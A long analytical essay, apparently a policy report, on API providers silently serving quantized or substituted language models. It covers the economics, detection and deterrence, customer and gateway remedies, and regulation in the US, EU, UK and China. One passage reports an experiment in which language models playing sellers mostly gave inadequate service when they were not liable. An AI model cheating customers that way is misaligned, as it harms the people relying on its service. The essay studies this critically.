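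Quantized models also run faster. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common GPU program for 4-bit weights produces 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second as the 16-bit version. If costs are proportional to GPU time, each token costs 17% to 29% less. A host that spends $200,000 a month on GPUs would save $33,000 to $57,000 a month. These speedups are for batches of up to 16 requests and may be smaller on a busier server.

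Serving a much smaller model can save far more. In their shadow API study, Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns, with one example of each:

| Pattern | Sold as | Price compared with the official API | Closest fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information premium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.1 to 7.25 times | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Discount substitution | GPT-5 | The same | GLM-4-9B |
| Resale markup | GPT-4o-mini | 1.09 times | Qwen2.5-7B |

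The substitution in the second row would be by far the most profitable if the fingerprint identified the model correctly, since the reseller would collect the full GPT-5 price for running a 9-billion-parameter model. But that endpoint did nearly as well as GPT-5 on competition mathematics, so the identification is doubtful. In the first row, the customer apparently got a newer model than the one named, and the main harm was the price. The third row is the most convincing case of a cheap model sold at a high price, because the endpoint's benchmark scores also fell.

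Customers can't rely on a higher price to protect them. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between price and loss of accuracy across 24 endpoints (p = 0.49). They say this refutes the idea that expensive shadow APIs are more faithful, but 24 endpoints from three services are too few to show that. The LessWrong post *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your* reports a similar case among established hosts, where the most expensive OpenRouter endpoint for Llama 3.3 70B used 8-bit numbers while a cheaper one used the original 16-bit format.

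### What the customer loses

Quantization does little damage to short answers, but small errors can build up when a model reasons at length. Lian and colleagues quantized three open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The 4-bit versions usually kept most of their accuracy, but the average length of the two Qwen3 models' reasoning grew by 4% to 43%, depending on the model and the quantization method. The 4-billion-parameter model took 292 seconds to finish one benchmark with 4-bit weights and 285 seconds with 16-bit weights, even though the 4-bit version produced each token faster.

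The customer usually pays for these extra tokens. Suppose quantization makes a model generate tokens 1.3 times as fast but use 12% more of them per task. The provider's cost per task falls by 14% (1.12 / 1.3 = 0.86), while the customer's bill rises by 12%. A provider that charges by the token therefore has no financial reason to notice the problem.

The quantization method greatly affects accuracy. On the AIME 2025 mathematics benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 77% of the problems at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it solved 50% with simple rounding and 80% with the two best methods. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gap between 77% and 80% is a single problem. A customer who sees "4-bit" on a label can't tell which method the provider used.

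Lian and colleagues also tested tasks that require several rounds of tool calls:

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.1% | 50.9% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.9% | 54.1% | 47.3% |

The evidence on safety is less clear. In the benchmarks Ferrara ran, quantized models still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased answer in multiple-choice tests. But at every level of compression, 24% to 27% of their answers to open-ended questions contained stereotypes. Whether this share rose with compression depended on which AI model judged the answers. The result is a good reason to test open-ended answers, but weak evidence that quantization makes them worse.

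### Cost per solved problem

The GLM 5.2 audit measured what customers paid for each correct answer. It used 30 hard mathematics problems, ran each one three times on three endpoints, and divided the total bill by the number of problems solved:

| Endpoint | Listed output price compared with Z.AI | Solved, out of 90 | Cost per solved problem compared with Z.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, FP8 | – | 88 | – |
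| DeepInfra, FP4 | 32% lower | 82 | 11% higher |
| Parasail, FP4 | The same | 85 | 40% higher |

On these figures, a customer who chose DeepInfra for its discount would have paid more than at Z.AI. Most of the difference in cost comes from five runaway answers, two at Parasail and three at DeepInfra, which reached the 65,536-token limit without giving a result. Parasail's runaways made up 27% of its bill, and without them its average request would have cost about the same as Z.AI's. DeepInfra's typical answer was about 6% longer than Z.AI's, so without its runaways a solved problem would have cost roughly 0.68 × 1.06 × 88/82 = 0.77 times as much as at Z.AI, still a large discount.

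Five runaways are too few to show that FP4 causes them, and the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of problems also favored Z.AI, because the audit kept only problems that Z.AI's endpoint had solved, and that endpoint had run away on four of the 45 candidates during screening. The audit is therefore evidence that FP4 made GLM's answers slightly longer, but weaker evidence that it made them more expensive overall.

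The same audit found much less harm for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had trained to run at 4 bits. DeepInfra's list price was 36% below DeepSeek's, and its customers saved 33% per solved problem. The second V4 Flash host cost 15% more per solved problem because of one runaway. Model Equality Testing distinguished both FP4 endpoints for GLM from the developer's endpoint, but neither FP4 endpoint for V4 Flash. Lian and colleagues also found that training a model with quantization in mind reduced errors and excess reasoning. Larger models tolerated 4-bit weights better, and scores on general benchmarks usually changed little.

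### Lemons and credence goods

If customers can't tell good service from bad, honest providers may be unable to charge enough to survive. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where buyers can't tell bad cars ("lemons") from good ones.

Suppose a million tokens from the genuine model cost $8 to produce and are worth $10 to a customer, while a million from a substitute cost $3 and are worth $4. If half the providers are honest and customers can't tell which, a million tokens are worth $7 on average, and customers won't pay more. Honest providers would lose at least $1 per million tokens, so they leave. Customers then realize that only substitutes remain and pay at most $4. Genuine tokens are no longer sold, although the trade would have benefited both sides.

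*LLM eBay* (2026) makes the same argument about fine-tuned models, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to shadow APIs. The market for open-weight models has not collapsed in this way, since audits have found many hosts that serve the right model. Customers buy repeatedly and can learn something from experience, and many developers sell access to their models directly.

Experience helps customers little when they can't judge a product's quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni called such products credence goods in 1973. Car repair is a typical example, because a driver whose car now works may never learn whether it needed the new part. Sarantinos (2026) argues in *The Graded Kilobyte* that AI inference is largely a credence good, since buyers often can't tell sound reasoning from plausible errors. This is true of a legal memo, but less so of a program the buyer can test.

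Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's 2006 analysis of credence goods distinguishes three ways to cheat. A mechanic can do too little, do too much, or charge for work that never happened. Each has an equivalent in inference:

- Serving a smaller model is doing too little.
- Unnecessary reasoning is doing too much. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show that providers gain from extra computing even if it barely improves the answer.
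- Inflating the token count is charging for work that never happened. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that paying by the token rewards this, and proposes paying by the character instead.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can work well, under some further assumptions, if customers can verify which service they received or if the seller is liable for inadequate service. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested these conditions with language models playing both sellers and customers. Most markets still broke down when customers could verify the service but sellers weren't liable. When sellers were liable, no customers received inadequate service, and all of them took part. Companies may behave differently from language models told to play sellers, but the result somewhat supports refunds as a remedy.

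### How much detection must cost

Suppose cheating saves a provider S dollars a month, an auditor catches it with probability d each month, and detection costs it L dollars. Cheating stops paying when

L > S / d

If cheating saves a provider $40,000 a month and the chance of detection is 5% each month, getting caught has to cost the provider more than $40,000 / 0.05 = $800,000 for honest service to pay. This is because the provider cheats for 20 months on average before anyone catches it, and saves $800,000 in that time.

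Most of this cost would normally come from lost customers. In 1981, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that a seller's future profits work like a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. Suppose a host earns $100,000 a month in profit and would lose half its business for a year after a scandal. It would lose $600,000, so cheating still pays in the example above. If auditors raise the monthly chance of detection to 10%, the loss needed to deter cheating falls to $400,000, and cheating no longer pays.

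The threat of losing customers does little to deter cheating if the provider has little future profit to lose. Customers who always choose the cheapest host therefore weaken this deterrent, because a host with almost no profit margin loses almost nothing when they leave. An anonymous reseller can also close and reopen under another name, so a bad reputation would do little harm to most shadow APIs.

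False positives also weaken deterrence, since an honest provider gains less from its honesty if auditors sometimes punish it anyway. If they do so with probability f each month, the condition becomes

L > S / (d − f)

With d = 5% and f = 1%, the required loss rises from $800,000 to $1 million. If f were also 5%, no penalty would be large enough.

Partial substitution can be even harder to deter. A provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests saves only $4,000 a month, but if the chance of detection falls to 0.2%, getting caught has to cost the provider $2 million to offset that saving.

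### Paying for results

Instead of punishing bad answers, customers could pay more for good ones. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes contracts in which an automatic check scores each answer and the payment depends on the score. The paper proves that the best such contracts correspond to the best statistical tests for distinguishing the genuine model from cheaper ones.

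In the simplest case, the customer pays only if the answer passes. Suppose the genuine model costs one cent more per answer than the substitute, and passes 90% of the time while the substitute passes 60% of the time. The payment for a passing answer must be at least

1 cent / (0.90 − 0.60) = 3.3 cents

At this price, serving the genuine model earns the provider an extra 0.3 × 3.3 = 1 cent per answer, which just covers its extra cost. If the substitute passed 88% of the time, the payment would have to be 50 cents. The formula has the same form as the one for deterrence, and in both cases it costs more to discourage a substitute that is harder to detect. The customer would also lose less from such a substitute, provided the check measures what the customer needs.

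*Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a customer who can divide a long series of requests among competing providers. The providers may secretly use cheaper models or inflate their token counts. The customer first sends each provider a trial batch and picks the one that gives the most value for its price. The customer then tells the winner how well the runner-up did, and keeps sending requests to the winner as long as it roughly matches that level. At the end, the customer sends every provider some unmonitored requests as a reward for honesty in the trial.

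Suppose three honest providers would give the customer 10, 8 and 5 cents of value per request after subtracting the price. The first provider wins the business but only has to deliver 8 cents of value to retain it, so it can cheat a little and keep the difference. Cao and colleagues prove that if a mechanism gives every provider a strategy that is nearly optimal whatever the others do, it can't guarantee the customer substantially more than the second-best value in the long run. A customer who wants good service therefore needs at least two good providers.

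In a simulation of a million requests to three providers, with about 4,000 trial requests for each, the best provider's most profitable strategy gave the customer about 611,000 units of value, compared with 808,000 if it had been completely honest. So even with a well-designed mechanism, the customer lost about a quarter of the possible value in this case.

The result also depends on the customer being able to score every answer. The simulation used a mathematical problem with a known solution, which avoids the credence problem. The simulation also assumes that providers don't collude, although the best two would have a strong reason to. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform on which providers bid for requests, and most requests go to the cheapest one that meets a quality threshold. That platform also needs a reliable measure of quality, or the auction will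 favor the providers that reduce quality the most to lower their bids.

Sarantinos suggests charging by the kilobyte of compressed output and not charging for reasoning at all. Padding would then earn a provider very little, because repetitive text compresses well. But the provider would bear the expense of long reasoning, so it would have a stronger reason to cut reasoning short. Sarantinos therefore pairs this pricing with an independent grader, which hides test questions in 0.05% of live traffic and never takes money from sellers for their grades. A provider with a million requests a day would get 500 tests. He claims that sellers couldn't learn to recognize the questions because the grader generates new ones each time, but sellers could still recognize their format.

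### What customers and gateways can do

The easiest step for a customer is to choose endpoints more carefully. OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* lists the precision labels an endpoint can have, from 4-bit to 32-bit formats, along with "unknown". According to documentation from the software company Pydantic, a customer can tell OpenRouter to use only certain providers, skip others, or accept only certain precisions. A customer who cares about precision should at least exclude "unknown". Filtering by label doesn't protect against false labels, or show how well the provider quantized the model.

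Pinning a single provider prevents a gateway from switching between hosts during an experiment. The LessWrong post describes a NeurIPS 2025 paper on reasoning models that sometimes produced illegible reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist revisited the work and found that legibility and skill differed drastically between providers, even at what seemed to be the same precision. Arun Jose, who wrote the paper, accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated his results. In nostalgebraist's own logs, one run used the hosts Nebius and DeepInfra in a 90 to 10 ratio, and another run with the same configuration used them in a 15 to 85 ratio.

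Pinning also helps providers build reputations. Customers who don't know which provider answered will probably blame the model, so a careless provider's reputation doesn't suffer. But a pinned provider can still change what it serves. Commenters on the post found that Claude Opus 4.6 behaved differently through OpenRouter than through Anthropic's own API, even when they had selected Anthropic as the provider.

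Published audits save customers from having to run their own tests. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares endpoints with the company's own copy of the official weights. It began with three models, and Artificial Analysis added more in November. An index like this lets customers compare accuracy as easily as price. However, it covers only a few tests of capability, as the LessWrong post points out. Providers could preserve the abilities it measures while safety behavior or rare outputs change.

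Customers can also pool their tests. If 20 customers each have an independent 5% chance of catching a cheating provider in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If they share their results, being caught would have to cost the provider in the earlier example only about $62,000, instead of $800,000, to make cheating unprofitable. But if each customer also has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider, there will be at least one false alarm in 18% of months. The group therefore needs to run a confirmatory test before it accuses anyone. It also needs a way to share the costs of testing, because customers who don't test benefit just as much from the results.

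Refunds would add a direct financial loss. If a provider bills $500,000 a month and has to refund three months' charges after a confirmed failure, it loses $1.5 million, almost twice the amount needed in the example. Customers could write the refund into their contracts, along with the reference, the test and the permitted deviation, because without those details the provider could dispute almost any result.

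A gateway can go further and delist a provider, which could then lose many customers. But a gateway that competes on price may be reluctant to lose its cheapest endpoints. Delisting is also harsh if the provider made an honest mistake, so the gateway should let it explain the result, fix the fault and return after passing a new test. A milder option is to send a failing endpoint fewer requests. Developers also have some influence. For example, Moonshot could withhold early access to new Kimi models from hosts that repeatedly fail its tests.

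### Whether publicity changes behavior

Publicity seems to work well on companies that want to keep their customers. Microsoft updated Azure's software after Artificial Analysis published Azure's low score on gpt-oss-120b. The host Umans withdrew its FP4 version of GLM 5.2 after a four-day trial in which users reported that the model's reasoning was collapsing. Umans now serves models only at the precision their developers trained them for. Neither case seems to have involved deliberate cheating, so these cases show that publicity and complaints can get mistakes corrected, but not that they deter fraud.

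The fall in positive horse-meat tests between 2013 and 2014 is more encouraging, because many of the original sellers presumably knew what they were selling. But the testing coincided with a public scandal and product recalls, and there was no comparison group of untested countries, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the tests.

Sellers may also respond to testing by hiding bad products, as some Cambodian shops apparently did with banned malaria tablets, or by making them pass the test, as Chinese milk suppliers did by adding melamine. A public ranking of endpoints could similarly lead providers to handle the ranking's test questions better than ordinary requests.

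Some sellers may advertise that they have passed a test. Zhang and colleagues found that several resellers had put "model verification passed" badges on their price pages, while new websites offered to test endpoints for substitution. A dishonest reseller can copy a badge for free, so badges are useful only if customers can check them with an independent tester.

A gateway could give anonymous resellers something to lose by holding back part of their revenue as a deposit and keeping it if they fail a confirmatory test. In the earlier example, the deposit would have to exceed $800,000, which few small resellers could afford. If the gateway's tests had a 50% chance of catching a cheating reseller each month, a deposit of a little over $80,000 would be enough.

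## What can regulators do?

Customers can leave a provider that cheats and gateways can delist it, but a public authority can order it to open its records, refund customers or pay a fine. Much of the law for this already exists, but as of early December 2026 there is no known enforcement action or lawsuit over a silently swapped or quantized model.

### False claims in US law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive commercial practices. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions. The statement's examples include bait and switch and "failure to perform promised services".

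Selling an 8-billion-parameter model as one with 70 billion would fairly clearly meet this test. Undisclosed 8-bit weights are a harder case. If the provider advertised "full precision", the claim was false. If it gave only the model's name, the FTC would have to show that reasonable customers take the name to imply 16-bit weights and would care about the difference. The provider could answer that benchmark scores hardly changed.

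The FTC doesn't have to prove that the provider meant to deceive anyone, so it could also act over a misconfiguration. Intent matters more for refunds. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the FTC usually has to win an order under Section 5 before it can seek refunds, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

The FTC has used Section 5 against AI companies. It announced five cases in September 2024, and according to Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply*, the standard in these and later cases is that a company must have reliable evidence for a claim about AI before making it. One later case concerned Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it scored 53% in tests on general text. A case about a substituted model would also compare an advertised product with its measured performance.

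The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) writes that the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about their capabilities. Giving a false model name seems to count as such a statement.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) might also help. It warns that altering a system's output "contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations" may be deceptive, and that truthful disclosure may prevent this. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* adds that the further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be. By that standard, a line deep in the documentation would be a poor way to tell customers that they are getting a different model. But the statement is only a proposal and creates no new duties. Inside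 Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that it responds to an executive order about developers who alter outputs to comply with state laws, so applying it to model substitution would extend it beyond that purpose.

### Consumer law in Europe and the gap for businesses

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics if they are likely to change an average consumer's decision. Courts and authorities can require a trader to supply evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. This power could be more useful than a fingerprint because the authority could require the provider to show that it ran the advertised model, rather than having to prove which model answered.

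A 2019 directive on digital content and services adds contractual rights. A digital service must match its description, and a trader who supplies it continuously bears the burden of proving that it matched. The trader may make changes beyond necessary maintenance only if the contract gives a valid reason for them, they cost the consumer nothing extra, and the trader explains them clearly.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans similar practices. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

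These rules protect people who buy mainly for private purposes, but most API customers are probably businesses. A start-up that builds a product on an API doesn't have the rights that someone with a chatbot subscription has. The EU and the UK have separate rules against misleading advertising to businesses, which cover a false model name on a price page but don't give the start-up a consumer's rights under the contract. The difference in protection between consumers and businesses is smaller in the US, where the FTC also protects small businesses.

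### Contract terms

商傳媒 notes that the law usually treats access to an AI model as a service, so the warranties that come with goods are hard to apply. A business customer therefore depends mainly on the wording of its contract, which decides most disputes.

According to gmagazine's *The line in the response object*, OpenRouter warns that some providers serve quantized weights at lower prices, that outputs can differ as a result, and that the customer's logs won't show it. A customer who accepted that warning could hardly claim that the gateway promised full precision. DeepSeek's listing at least gives a dated version, but it doesn't give the precision.

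A claim against a provider can depend on exactly what it promised, as in a current dispute over usage limits. A subscriber to Anthropic's $200-a-month Max plan sued in June 2026, claiming that the company had oversold how much use the plan allowed. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage* reports that the case centers on emails that allegedly told customers how much weekly use of each model to expect. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that Anthropic asked the court in September to dismiss the case, arguing that subscribers were ignoring the actual wording of its promises. A provider accused of quantization could make the same argument if its contract named only a model.

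A better contract would name the model's dated version and the precision of its weights and key-value cache. It would also require the provider to give notice before changing any of these and to keep its routing logs for a fixed period, such as six months.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no general rule that a provider must serve the model it names. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. A company that modifies such a model takes on these duties only if the change is large. European Commission guidelines set the threshold by the computing used for the modification, at a third of that used to train the original model.

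Quantizing a model takes far less computation than the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴. Running a million tokens through the model to fine-tune the rounding takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 14 million times fewer than the threshold. The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not which model it uses.

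It matters more when a customer builds the model into a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The company that sells the system will have to declare and maintain the system's accuracy. It will also need a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access they provide. A hidden swap could unknowingly put that company in breach, so it would have good reason to demand proof of the model's identity. However, under the 2026 amendment, these duties will not apply before December 2027.

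### Cases that come close

A proposed class action against the AI search company Perplexity alleges something closer to a silent downgrade. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* reports that two subscribers accuse the company of "dramatically" reducing its services partway through fixed-term contracts, without notice. The complaint is about the services they could use, not which model answered.

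Chinese authorities have acted against sellers who exploit the names of well-known models. China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* translates the official summaries. In one case, a Shanghai company ran a paid service called "ChatGPT Online" and described it as the Chinese version of ChatGPT. The authorities fined it 62,692.70 yuan for the confusion this caused, although the service did call OpenAI's API. This is almost the reverse of substitution, since customers got the developer's model under a misleading brand.

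Criminal cases in Shanghai have concerned how resellers obtain access. IT之家's *男子用AI破解AI平台接口* (2026) reports a case in which the victim was an AI platform. A man used more than four million accounts to collect the platform's free credits, sold the computing power, and received a three-year suspended sentence. Another reseller announced in May 2026 that police had detained him for 37 days over illegally obtained model access, according to 中国新闻周刊's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). He closed his service and said he couldn't refund customers' prepaid balances.

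The same magazine reports that on 8 June China's Ministry of State Security warned that some resellers pass off low-end models as high-end ones. In the text published by Xinhua, *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026), the ministry advises users who notice a problem to stop using the service and keep evidence. But the hotline it gives is for threats to national security, so a customer who simply got the wrong model would have to complain elsewhere. Chinese consumer law allows a defrauded buyer to claim three times the price paid, or 500 yuan if that is more. Someone who bought a few dollars' worth of tokens could therefore claim 500 yuan, but would have to prove the fraud and find out who runs the service.

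### What medicine and food control built

Medicine and food regulators have spent decades building ways to share suspicions, confirm them and let sellers respond. Since 2013, national medicine regulators have reported suspected products to WHO's Global Surveillance and Monitoring System. WHO compares each report with its database, looks for matches in other countries and can issue a public alert. In October 2022, after dozens of children had died in the Gambia, WHO named four contaminated cough syrups and their manufacturer and asked other countries to look for the syrups.

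Under the EU's Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed, a national authority has 48 hours to report a serious risk that needs rapid action, and the European Commission has 24 hours to pass the alert on. The public version generally leaves out company names. The system was built around health risks and was poorly suited to cases like horse meat sold as beef, so the EU created a separate network for food fraud in 2013.

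A similar network for APIs could include consumer authorities, gateways and developers. If several resellers buy from the same upstream supplier, customers of all of them would know what to check after an alert about one.

Official laboratories do the tests that count in a food case. In the EU they generally need accreditation, meaning an outside body has checked their methods and competence. A food business whose product fails can get a second expert opinion at its own expense. In England, inspectors normally divide a formal sample into three parts for the official analyst, the business, and the Government Chemist, who can act as referee if the results conflict.

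The horse-meat scandal also exposed weaknesses in the companies' own checks. The British government asked Chris Elliott, a food scientist at Queen's University Belfast, to review the system. The Elliott Review of 2014 recommended a specialist food crime unit, more unannounced audits, and a safe way for companies to share information about suspected fraud. The government set up a National Food Crime Unit, and in 2015 food companies founded a network that pools members' test results after an independent party removes the companies' names.

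That network is a good model for APIs, because gateways and large customers already hold a lot of test data but may fear lawsuits or embarrassment if they publish it. The comparison is weaker on registration. EU food businesses have to register with the authorities, so inspectors know whom to visit, but Zhang and colleagues found a valid corporate registration for only one of the 17 shadow APIs they studied.

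### A procedure for APIs

A case would start with a complaint or the regulator's own screening. A useful complaint would include the endpoint's address, the model name, the bill, and timestamped records of requests and answers. Regulators shouldn't rely on complaints alone, because customers rarely notice a good substitute. Users of shadow APIs may also hesitate to complain, since model developers' terms prohibit resale.

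The next step is to confirm the finding covertly, using ordinary paid accounts and a different type of test. EU consumer authorities already have the power to make test purchases under a cover identity and test what they buy. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the shadow API operators during their audit because doing so could have changed how the endpoints behaved or whether they stayed online.

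The regulator must preserve the evidence as it collects it. It can't keep a sealed sample of an endpoint, but it can save every request, answer, timestamp and receipt, along with reference answers from the same hour. It should also deposit a hash of these files with an outside body that day, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed later. Neither the hash nor ordinary web encryption proves that the answers came from the provider. With web encryption, both sides hold the same session keys, so the tester could forge a transcript. Two independent laboratories should therefore buy access and test separately, unless the provider signs its answers.

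Before revealing the result, the regulator should order the provider to preserve its routing logs, server settings and invoices. The regulator should then give the provider the saved evidence, a chance to commission its own analysis, and a deadline to reply.

Regulators can check a provider's reply with simple arithmetic. Food inspectors compare how much of an ingredient a company bought with how much it sold, and regulators can do the same with tokens. If a reseller billed customers for 900 million GPT-5 tokens in a month but its invoices show that it bought only 300 million, it has to explain the other 600 million. Stored answers to repeated questions might account for some of them. Regulators can also check whether a host has enough memory for the model it sells. A host whose only server has four 141-gigabyte GPUs has 564 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is enough for the 420-gigabyte FP4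 copy of GLM 5.2 but not the 744-gigabyte FP8 copy.

Sanctions should depend on what the investigation finds:

| Finding | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Honest fault, quickly corrected | Notice to affected customers, and a retest |
| False precision label | Corrected label and partial refunds |
| Different model, without a credible explanation | Full refunds, a fine and a public decision |
| Repeated substitution, or software that recognizes audits | Larger fine, suspension of sales, possible criminal referral |

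EU food law requires fines for fraud to reflect at least the seller's gain or a percentage of its turnover. To base a fine on gain, a regulator needs evidence of how long the cheating lasted. A provider that saves $40,000 a month by cheating for 20 months gains $800,000. If the regulator can prove only the last three months, a fine equal to the proven gain would be $120,000, and the provider would keep the other $680,000. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to require providers to keep logs for a long time.

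A public notice should give the endpoint, the dates, the test, the difference found and the provider's reply. It should also say whether the regulator identified a different model or only found a mismatch with the advertised one. EU food authorities may publish results about a named business if they first give it a chance to comment, taking into account how urgent the case is. An endpoint that injects malicious code would justify an immediate warning.

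### Cost and wrongful accusations

Testing would be cheap compared with staff. Screening 800 endpoints four times a year at $5 per screening would cost $16,000, while five specialists at $150,000 each would cost $750,000. Small countries could share a laboratory, as they already share food alerts.

An accusation could ruin an honest host, even if the regulator withdrew it a month later. The safest course is to keep flags confidential until a second laboratory has confirmed them and the provider has replied. Ireland's food authority did something similar when it found horse DNA in 10 of 27 beef burgers. It had a German laboratory check the results before announcing them in January 2013, about two months after buying the first samples. Customers kept eating the burgers in the meantime. With APIs, the fault may also disappear during a long delay, so regulators should confirm it quickly and take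 more time over the provider's explanation.

### Resellers beyond reach

Fines have little effect on an anonymous reseller abroad, but regulators can pressure the companies it depends on, such as payment services, online marketplaces and upstream suppliers. EU consumer authorities can also restrict access to a website, but only if nothing else works and consumers face serious harm.

Pressure on suppliers seems to have had some effect in China. A reseller told 中国新闻周刊 that upstream distributors now refuse applicants without a license to run an internet service. But licensing would not make every reseller lawful. A lawyer in the same report said there is no fully compliant way to resell models such as Claude and GPT in mainland China, so some demand will probably move to new unlicensed sites. Customers can lose their prepaid balances each time a site closes. Regulators may protect more people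 by publicly naming these sites and warning customers not to keep large balances than by issuing fines they never collect.

### Trade secrets

Providers will object that their routing rules, server settings and prompts are trade secrets. EU law already requires an authority that demands evidence for a claim to take the trader's legitimate interests into account. Regulators often do not need the sensitive material. The weights of an open model are public, and a reseller can show invoices without revealing how its software works. Inspectors can examine the rest confidentially and publish only whether it matched the provider's claim.

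Substitution is hardest to check when a developer is suspected of replacing its own closed model with another, because nobody else holds the genuine weights. A regulator could require attestation for such services, at least those sold at a premium as one specific model. A blanket requirement would be harder to justify, because attestation needs particular hardware, which large companies can afford more easily than small hosts, and because audits so far have found the strongest evidence of substitution among resellers, not at developers' own APIs.
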